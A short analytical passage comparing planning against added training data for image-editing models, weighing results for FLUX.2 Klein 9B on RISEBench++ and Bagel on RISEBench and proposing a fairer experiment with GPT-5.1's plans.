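In the published results, planning helped more than added data. A planner tripled FLUX.2 Klein 9B's score on RISEBench++, while training on 100,000 examples doubled Bagel's score on the smaller RISEBench. But the editing models and test cases differ, and Bagel was already writing out its own reasoning, which left less for the new examples to add. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5.1's plans to Bagel before and after it trains on the added examples. If the plans helped the trained version much less, that would suggest the examples mainly taught Bagel to work out the outcome, and if they helped both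 versions equally, that the examples mainly improved its drawing.
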